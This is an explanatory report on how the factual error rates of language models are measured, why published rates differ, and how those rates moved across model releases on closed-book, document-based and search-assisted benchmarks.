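# Forecasting how fast the factual error rates of language models fall

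## What is a factual error rate, and why do published rates differ so much?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes make *factual errors*, which are statements presented as fact that are false according to an agreed source. The more common term, *hallucination*, covers false or unsupported statements that a model presents as known, though the exact definition varies slightly between tests. Developers announce with most new releases that such errors have become rarer. Forecasting how rare they will be in a year or two requires a series of error rates that all measure the same thing, but most published rates are not comparable. They differ in the setting, the formula, what counts as one error and how answers are marked.

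### How a model comes to state facts

Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a birthday is missing from the text or rare in it, the model can still produce a date in the right format. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers refine the model, often to reduce such errors, although most tests reward a lucky guess more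 than admitting ignorance.

A *model generation* is one of a developer's successive major releases, such as GPT-5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. The label is partly marketing, as when OpenAI presented *GPT-6 Astra* as "a new generation of intelligence". Each generation also includes several models, some of them cheaper "mini" versions, and settings that allow longer reasoning before the answer. A trend line that runs from a mini model to a full-sized one therefore reflects the difference in size as well as progress.

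Testers count errors in three settings. The first is *closed-book questions*, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search. SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 set of 4,326 short questions, is a standard test of this kind. The second is *grounded answers*, which must follow from documents or search results given to the model. Here even a true statement can count as an error if those sources do not support it. The third is everyday use, where developers check the claims in replies to real users.

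The test setting alone can greatly change a model's error rate. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on a cleaned-up 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55% correctly from memory, but performance was nearly perfect with tools such as search. Rates from everyday use also depend on which conversations are sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI deliberately chose this error-prone sample and does not present it as typical traffic.

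### Five rates from the same answers

A response to a short closed-book question can be correct, wrong or an *abstention*. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, counts an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An answer that contradicts the reference is wrong, even if the model hedges. Anything else is an abstention, meaning the model declines to answer or says it does not know.

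Here *c*, *w* and *a* are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and *N* is their total. The table shows five rates calculated from SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for two of its small models, the older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on 1. The newer model got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52.

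| Rate | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong-answer share | w / N | 75% | 26% |
| Error among attempts | w / (c + w) | 75/99 ≈ 76% | 26/48 ≈ 54% |
| AA hallucination rate | w / (N − c) | 75/76 ≈ 99% | 26/78 ≈ 33% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) / N | −51 | −4 |

By accuracy alone, the newer model is slightly worse. It gives two fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions, and accuracy reflects only the first change. The other rates all improve, but by very different amounts. The wrong-answer share falls by about two-thirds, or one and a half halvings. Error among attempts falls by a little over a quarter, or about half of one halving. A forecaster extrapolating from these two models would therefore estimate progress about three times as fast using the wrong-answer share as using error among attempts.

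Both formulas are valid. The wrong-answer share is the number of wrong answers a user gets per hundred questions asked. Error among attempts is the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one. The two measures compare models differently whenever the models abstain at different rates. Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were both wrong on about 46% of the questions they attempted. But GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 36%, so their wrong-answer shares were about 44% and 16%.

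The *AA hallucination rate* is named after Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. The test grades some answers as partly correct, meaning accurate but not at the right level of detail, and these count in the denominator but not as wrong. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one, but newspapers and vendors easily misread it as the share of all answers that are false.

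A model's share of wrong answers can differ widely from its AA hallucination rate. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Since only 21% were not correct, its AA hallucination rate is roughly 57%. The very small LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, among the lowest of all, because it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The wrong-answer share equals the AA hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly, so a model can halve its wrong answers purely by learning more facts while its AA hallucination rate stays the same.

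The *net score* is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Its weakness is that a model that refused every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. SimpleQA's headline number is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. It is 24 for o4-mini and 30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score leaves an incentive to guess. It follows from the formula that one more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, which for o4-mini means any chance above 12%.

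How often a model abstains also depends on the tester's instructions. AA-Omniscience tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model that abstains half the time under that instruction might abstain far less without it.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the example of a calibrated model that gets 75% of answers correct when its confidence in them is 75%. Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage with each answer, and all of the models gave percentages that were too high. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and compared how often its most frequent answer came up with how often that answer was correct. By this second measure, o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, was roughly calibrated.

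A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have a high error rate, as when it reports 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time. Good calibration makes a sensible rule for abstaining possible. Under the net score, where a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, answering raises the expected score once confidence passes 50%. Wei and colleagues also describe a harsher version in which a wrong answer loses nine points, which raises the threshold to 90%.

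### What counts as one error

Some questions have more than one defensible answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. GPT-5.5 gave every documented answer on 50% of them, some but not all on 47%, and failed on under 3%. Its error rate is therefore under 3% if incomplete answers count as correct, and about 50% if they count as errors.

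Researchers can measure errors in longer answers per claim or per answer. The *claim-level error rate* is the share of claims that are false. The *response-level error rate* is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. If each claim is false with probability *e*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At a claim-level rate of 2%, an answer with ten claims then has an 18% chance of containing an error.

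Claim-level and response-level error rates can move almost independently. On the flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to the newer model making more claims per response. The increase need not be large. If the 23% is read as a cut in the claim-level rate, it would lower a hypothetical rate of 4% to 3.1%. If answers also grew from ten claims to between twelve and thirteen, the response-level rate would fall only from 33.5% to 32.5%.

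Error rates also depend on how severe an error must be to count. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, using 142 questions that a legal expert wrote. GPT-4 often had slightly lower overall rates than GPT-5, both per claim and per answer. GPT-5 had consistently lower rates under a stricter definition, which the paper links to claims that directly contradict the evidence. Which model errs less therefore depends on whether an unsupported claim counts as much as a contradicted one.

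Error rates on short questions also don't carry over to long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked both alone and as part of a more complex request. The answers often differed. For example, a model could give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it directly but get it wrong in an account of his life.

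### How far to trust the grader

A language model, called a *grader model*, usually marks these tests instead of a person. It receives the question, the reference answer, the answer under test, and written rules with examples, and it returns a grade. Researchers check graders against human raters, often with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

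Graders agree closely with people on short answers that have clear references. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with two of the grades. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.97 and 0.93 between a grader and two human annotators on 400 short answers, and 0.95 between the two annotators.

Graders and humans agree less often when the judgment is harder. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) had two graduate students label 200 single claims as true or false. The grader agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77%, but the students agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so human labels are themselves a shaky standard for single claims. Abstentions are also hard to identify. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a grader and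 a human agreed on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader labeled the response an abstention and the human did not.

Grading errors distort a published error rate most when they lean in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that the grader and humans agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, but nearly all the disagreements were answers that the grader failed and the humans passed. The error rate was therefore 38% by the grader's marks and 28% by the humans'.

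A grader's instructions can affect the measured error rate more than the choice of grader. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers from three small models, then ran several graders under different instructions. One version counted anything the short reference answer did not support as a hallucination, while another counted only contradictions and false specifics. GPT-5.4 overstated the hallucination rate by 36 to 48 percentage points under the first version, but was never more than 8 points off under the second. For Mistral-7B, it flagged 99% of answers under the first version, while the human labelers found errors in 51%. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed within 7 points under both versions, so a badly worded rule can mislead one capable grader and not another.

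Smaller rule changes also shift scores. The original SimpleQA grader failed an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer, which alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its general index of model ability in August, scores rose slightly, which the company attributed to more robust grading.

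Grader mistakes also distort measured error rates more as models improve. To check SimpleQA's reference answers, Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 turned out to be right. Wrongly failing 1.5% of answers makes little difference for a model that gets 75% of questions wrong, but it would raise the measured rate from 3% to 4.5% for a model that gets 3% wrong.

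## How have error rates moved on questions answered from memory?

Most of the trend data on closed-book questions comes from SimpleQA, its cleaned-up version SimpleQA Verified, and AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience has the best series of comparable results for recent models. In November 2025 its most accurate models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 answered about 39% wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. In December 2026 the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% correctly and about 12% wrongly, on a harder set of questions. Error rates have fallen a great deal in a year, but unevenly, because the share of wrong answers depends on how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

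### The three tests

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions that people wrote for OpenAI. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time and that anyone could have looked up by the end of 2023. One asks on what date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold. A second person answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only those where the two answers agreed. To make the questions hard, they allowed one only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Science and technology is the largest subject, with 858 questions, ahead of politics and art. About a third of the answers are dates, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

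Google released SimpleQA Verified in September 2025. Haas and colleagues had found the original SimpleQA repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They first removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled one another, which left 2,664. Next they cut 809 questions whose sources restrict crawling by AI companies. They then balanced the subjects and answer types, which left 1,218, and resolved conflicts between sources, which left 1,073. Finally, they dropped questions that leading models all answered correctly until 1,000 remained.

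AA-Omniscience tests professional knowledge more than trivia. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent running on GPT-5 to draft the questions from authoritative sources and then revise or discard any that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions include who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (Carl Ginet) and which version of the software library NumPy introduced a certain option. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025, so newer models gain little from later training data alone.

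Version 1.1 replaced the first version in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and drops earlier ones that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

A test with more questions can detect smaller changes. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 questions and a little over 1 point on 6,000.

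### SimpleQA scores in 2024 and 2025

In the first results, from October 2024, no model answered half of SimpleQA correctly. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and abstained on only 1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, got 43% right and 48% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, but it got only 36% wrong because it abstained on the other 35%. The older Claude 3 Sonnet got the fewest wrong, 19%, but only 6% right. The models already differed widely in how often they guessed instead of abstaining. By the formula for the AA hallucination rate, GPT-4o would have scored 98% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51%.

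A year later, results on SimpleQA Verified showed that the accuracy of OpenAI's models had risen clearly up to o3 but not from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-4o got 34% of the questions right, GPT-4.1 got 40%, o3 got 52%, and GPT-5, the newest of the four, got 51%. GPT-5 still gave fewer wrong answers than o3 (44% against 48%), mainly because it abstained on 5% of the questions and o3 on less than 1%.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs Haas and colleagues' SimpleQA Verified benchmark itself, has told models since August 2026 to guess when they are unsure. Among the models it retested, abstentions fell to under 1% on average, so nearly every response that isn't correct is wrong. A rising score now means only that the model knows more.

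### AA-Omniscience results by model

The table below covers the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few sources publish the share of wrong answers directly, but it equals accuracy minus the net score. For Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best net score at launch in November 2025, that is 36 minus 4.8, or about 31%.

Most of the rows up to February 2026 come from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues, which lists accuracy and the AA hallucination rate for hundreds of model settings. For those rows, the wrong-answer share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. The subtraction also helps catch errors in such lists. The March copy gives Claude Opus 4.1 a hallucination rate of 0%, which cannot be right because the model got 31% of the questions wrong. The 0% probably reflects missing data.

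Claude Opus 4.7 has a net score of 26 and an AA hallucination rate of 36%, which imply an accuracy of about 46%. If *A* is accuracy, *H* the hallucination rate and *S* the net score, all as fractions, then *S* = *A* − *H*(1 − *A*), so *A* = (*S* + *H*) / (1 + *H*), which is 0.62 / 1.36 for Opus 4.7. The same formula gives 57% for GPT-5.5, which matches its published accuracy.

Two rows contain upper limits. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 in early September 2026. No OpenAI model was among the three most accurate settings, the third of which was 65% accurate, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65% and its wrong-answer share at most about 21%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% and a net score of at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry on version 1.1. By the formula above, its accuracy is at most about 65%.

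| Model | Release | Test version | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o (August version) | Aug 2024 | 1 | 24% | 59% | 45% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 1 | 35% | 69% | 45% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1 | 38% | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1 | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 1 | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 1 | 44% | 80% | 45% |
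| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 1 | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Summer 2026 | 1 | ≤ 65% | ≤ 60% | ≤ 21% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 | 28% | 39% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 1 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 1 | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 1 | 46% | 61% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 1 | 46% | 36% | 20% |
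| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 1 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 1 | 61% | 62% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Summer 2026 | 1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | **1.1** | 79% | 57% | 12% |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 1 | 39% | 87% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 1 | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 1 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
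| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | **1.1** | ≤ 65% | 4% | < 4% |

Differences of two or three points in this table mean little, because the published results for a given model have drifted by about that much over time. GPT-5's accuracy was 39% at launch and 41% in the March copy. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a net score of 40 for Claude Fable 5 in June, and the August leaderboard showed 43. The company's grader upgrade in August may explain part of that rise. Random variation between runs is small, as net scores hardly changed when Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models.

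Anthropic's safeguards redirect some of the Fable models' questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its general index on Fable 5. Most of those tasks were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, so Fable 5's AA-Omniscience score partly measures the older model.

Each figure is also an average over very different subjects. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science.

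### OpenAI

The accuracy of OpenAI's models rose from 24% to 57% in the twenty months between GPT-4o's August 2024 version and GPT-5.5, with only one small drop among the models in the table. Their AA hallucination rate had no consistent trend. It climbed to 87% with o3, fell to 51% with GPT-5.1, and rose again to 80% with GPT-5.2 a month later.

These swings had the largest effect on the number of wrong answers. Per hundred questions, GPT-5.1 gave 3 fewer correct answers than GPT-5 and 17 fewer wrong ones. GPT-5.2 then gave 6 more correct answers than GPT-5.1 and 13 more wrong ones. A forecaster who compared only one of these pairs would have expected rapid progress or concluded that errors were getting worse, depending on the pair.

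GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, but *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article on its launch, put its hallucination rate at 86%, far above those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered 37% of questions wrongly, a larger share than GPT-5.1, even though its accuracy was much higher. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score in the September copy of the leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues, and its share of wrong answers was at least 16 points lower than GPT-5.5's. Its accuracy was at most 8 points higher, which cannot explain the whole drop, so it must also have guessed less.

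### Anthropic

Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates in the launch results of Jackson and colleagues: 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 48% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They lost that advantage with Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose to 60%. But Opus 4.5 also answered more questions correctly, which almost offset the higher rate, and the wrong-answer share stayed between 31% and 33% from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6.

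Opus 4.7 cut the wrong-answer share to 20% entirely by abstaining more, with no gain in accuracy. Opus 5's accuracy was about 15 points higher, but it guessed on so many of the remaining questions that its wrong-answer share rose to 24%.

Opus 5 guesses much more readily than Opus 4.8, but reports differ on how much more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives a rise of 14 points, to 50%. The August leaderboard from Artificial Analysis shows an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which imply 62%. The 62% figure fits better with a later figure that Opus 5 attempts 88% of the questions.

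The Fable models are a separate, more capable class, and the first was about 20 points more accurate than Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 improved little on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 attempted 93% of the questions and raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate rose from 64% to 73%. Per hundred questions, it gave about two more correct answers and two more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. Fable 5.2 shows the largest improvement in the line, and the table probably understates it because version 1.1 is harder for most models.

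### Google

Wrong answers fell most steeply in Google's line, from 53% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to under 4% with Gemini 4 Carbon sixteen months later. The first drop, with Gemini 3 Pro, came from greater knowledge. Accuracy rose by 17 points, but the model almost never abstained, and the hallucination rate rose from 87% to 91%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months after Gemini 3 Pro, and its accuracy was less than one point lower. But its hallucination rate was 50%, down from 91%, and its share of wrong answers was 22%, down from 40%.

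Gemini 4 Carbon continued in the same direction and now ties with Gemini 4 Argon for the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Unlike the very small models that also have low rates, these two are large, capable systems. Their caution still leaves many questions without a full answer. For Carbon, the share is at least a third if its accuracy is at most 65%, compared with only about 9% for Fable 5.2. Whether Carbon or Fable 5.2 is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Fable 5.2 has the better net score because each wrong answer cancels one correct answer in that measure.

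### Knowledge and abstention move separately

One can ask how far the wrong-answer share would have moved if only accuracy or only the hallucination rate had changed. The answer differs by developer:

- **OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.** The wrong-answer share fell from 49% to 37%. All of this came from knowledge, since the hallucination rate rose slightly.
- **Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.1.** Greater knowledge alone would have cut wrong answers from 31% to 16%. More guessing pushed the figure back up to 24%.
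- **Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.** Greater knowledge alone would have cut wrong answers from 53% to 39%. More abstention brought them down to 22%.

Accuracy has risen in all three lines, apart from small dips and plateaus. The hallucination rate has moved by 25 points or more between neighbouring releases several times, in both directions. Other developers' models show similar jumps. Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, while the April 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues lists two versions of Grok 4.20 at 22% and 17%.

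A likely reason is that accuracy and the hallucination rate depend on different stages of training. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, which is slow and expensive to repeat. Post-training can quickly change whether it answers or abstains when unsure. The releases in which accuracy stood still and the hallucination rate fell sharply, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, fit this explanation, but their scores don't prove it.

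Models that abstain more have also lost surprisingly few correct answers. Per hundred questions, GPT-5.1 lost 3 correct answers compared with GPT-5 and avoided 17 wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less than 1 and avoided 18, and Opus 4.7 lost about 1 and avoided 13. These are differences between totals, so if a model also learned new facts, abstaining may have lost it more correct answers than the figures suggest. Still, a model that abstained at random would have lost far more. The models evidently contain some usable information about which questions they are likely to get wrong, and the earlier releases were not using it.

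Two cautions apply to reading the hallucination rate as a measure of a model's tendency to guess rather than abstain. The first is that abstention depends heavily on the instructions. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without added instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 2% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%. On AA-Omniscience, whose instructions encourage abstention, Gemini 3.1 Pro left about 22% without a full answer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 36%. The gap between the two models was 62 points on the first test and 14 on the second, though the questions also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low error rate on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to users who ask questions without such instructions.

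The second is that each model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and these differ between models. For Claude Opus 4.1 they were 64% of the test, and for Fable 5.2 they are about the hardest 21% of a harder test. A model may recognise its ignorance more easily on very obscure questions, or less easily if it knows a little about everything. A change in the rate therefore reflects both a change in the model's behaviour and a change in the questions counted.

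Artificial Analysis now treats the two as separate abilities. Its general index of model ability used to include the net score, but the current version gives a 10% weight to accuracy and a 5% weight to one minus the hallucination rate. No model yet leads on both. A model with the accuracy of Fable 5.2 and the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon would answer fewer than 1% of the questions wrongly and have a net score of about 78, above the current best of 67.

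## How have error rates moved with documents, with search and in everyday use?

Many people who use a chatbot for factual work give it a document or let it search the web. This removes most errors on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Error rates are far higher on longer tasks. They have also fallen, but testers have changed the documents, graders and definitions so often that no single series covers several model generations.

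### Summaries and other answers from a document

A summary is the simplest kind of grounded answer, because the model is given everything the summary may contain. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents, has tested models' summaries since 2023. The model receives an article and must summarise it using only that text. Vectara's own grader model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so each summary counts once, however many unsupported details it contains. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate and reports an "answer rate" separately.

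In November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed error rates of 3.0% for GPT-4, 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.1% for Llama 2 70B. By April 2025, the best models on the leaderboard had rates between 0.7% and 1.2%. Vectara had replaced the grader between those dates, so the two tables don't show how much of the apparent fall, two halvings in a year and a half, came from the models. The leading models were also too close together to rank, because a 1% rate measured on 1,000 articles has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way.

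Vectara switched to a harder set of articles in November 2025. It has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). About half are complex texts, such as technical manuals for electronic devices, and the subjects now include law, medicine and finance. Error rates rose sharply, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all exceeding 10% and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro reaching 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Vectara found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally on longer articles too. A chart that joined the old and new sets would show the error rates of leading models rising about tenfold within 2025, mainly because the articles they had to summarise changed.

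A different grader can have a similar effect. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) presents a grader that sees examples of hallucinations people have already marked in other summaries of the same article. None of the twelve models it lists has a rate below 6%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a rate of 15.9%, and GPT-4.1, from five months later, has a rate of 11.9%. The tasks also differ from Vectara's, so the grader doesn't explain the whole gap with Vectara's rates. But the same grader scored both OpenAI models on the same tasks, so the drop of a quarter between them is better evidence of a trend than the much larger fall on Vectara's original leaderboard.

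FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) covers more kinds of request, with models asked to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. About half of the examples come from medicine and law. Grader models first check whether the response deals with the request, then whether the document supports everything in the response. Without the first check, a model could avoid errors by saying almost nothing. The final score is the average of the scores on a public and a private set of examples.

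Grounding is now one of four parts of a larger FACTS suite, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for models from the second half of 2025:

| Model | From memory | From a document | About an image | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 73.2% |

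The models' scores differ by up to 46 points when they answer from memory, but by less than 8 points when they answer from a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro's advantage in knowledge greatly reduced its wrong answers on closed-book tests, but gives it no lead over GPT-5 when a document is supplied. A forecast for document-based answers therefore can't simply reuse the closed-book trend. The document-based scores also don't convert directly into error rates, since a response can fail by ignoring part of the request.

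### HalluHard

Summarization tests check whether a model sticks to a source it is given. HalluHard, released in February 2026, tests long answers for which the model has to supply the sources itself. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

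A grader splits the answers into single claims, searches the web for each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the reference is real, is correct and supports what the model wrote. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it requires SimpleQA's answers to stay the same over time, so the claim fails.

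To save money, they judged 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based subjects and drew five claims at random from each answer, which gives up to 1,500 claims per subject. Because the number per answer is fixed, a model that writes long answers does not contribute more claims. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so they judged each one as a whole and failed it if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The average in the last column below therefore combines error rates per claim for three subjects with an error rate per answer for programming.

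| Model | Medical | Research | Legal | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
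| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

These rates are high partly because the questions are hard and partly because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. They are a poor measure of how often a typical answer misleads someone. They are more useful for comparing models, since the same grader scored every model on the same questions.

GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, and its average error rate was 17% lower with reasoning and 18% lower without it. At that pace the rate would halve in about fifteen months, though a comparison of only two models is weak evidence of a trend.

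Web search cut the average error rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 29% for GPT-5.2, but the benefit varied widely by subject. Search reduced Opus 4.5's error rate from about 85% to under 30% on research and medical questions. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions, as did Opus 4.5 on programming questions.

Larger models made fewer errors. In the GPT-5 family without reasoning, the average error rate fell from 85.1% for the nano version to 75.9% for mini and 71.8% for the full model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 averaged 79.5%, 65.6% and 60.0%.

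More reasoning did not consistently lower error rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so most of the improvement came from switching reasoning on. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was no better than its ordinary one. Models also wrote more at higher effort. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different references at low effort and 1,073 at high. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed answers create more openings for error.

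The most useful result for a forecaster is Fan and colleagues' split between bad references and bad content on the research questions. With search, the share of claims with an invented or wrong reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Content failures, in which the source does not support the claim, remained much more common, at 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus 4.5 with search.

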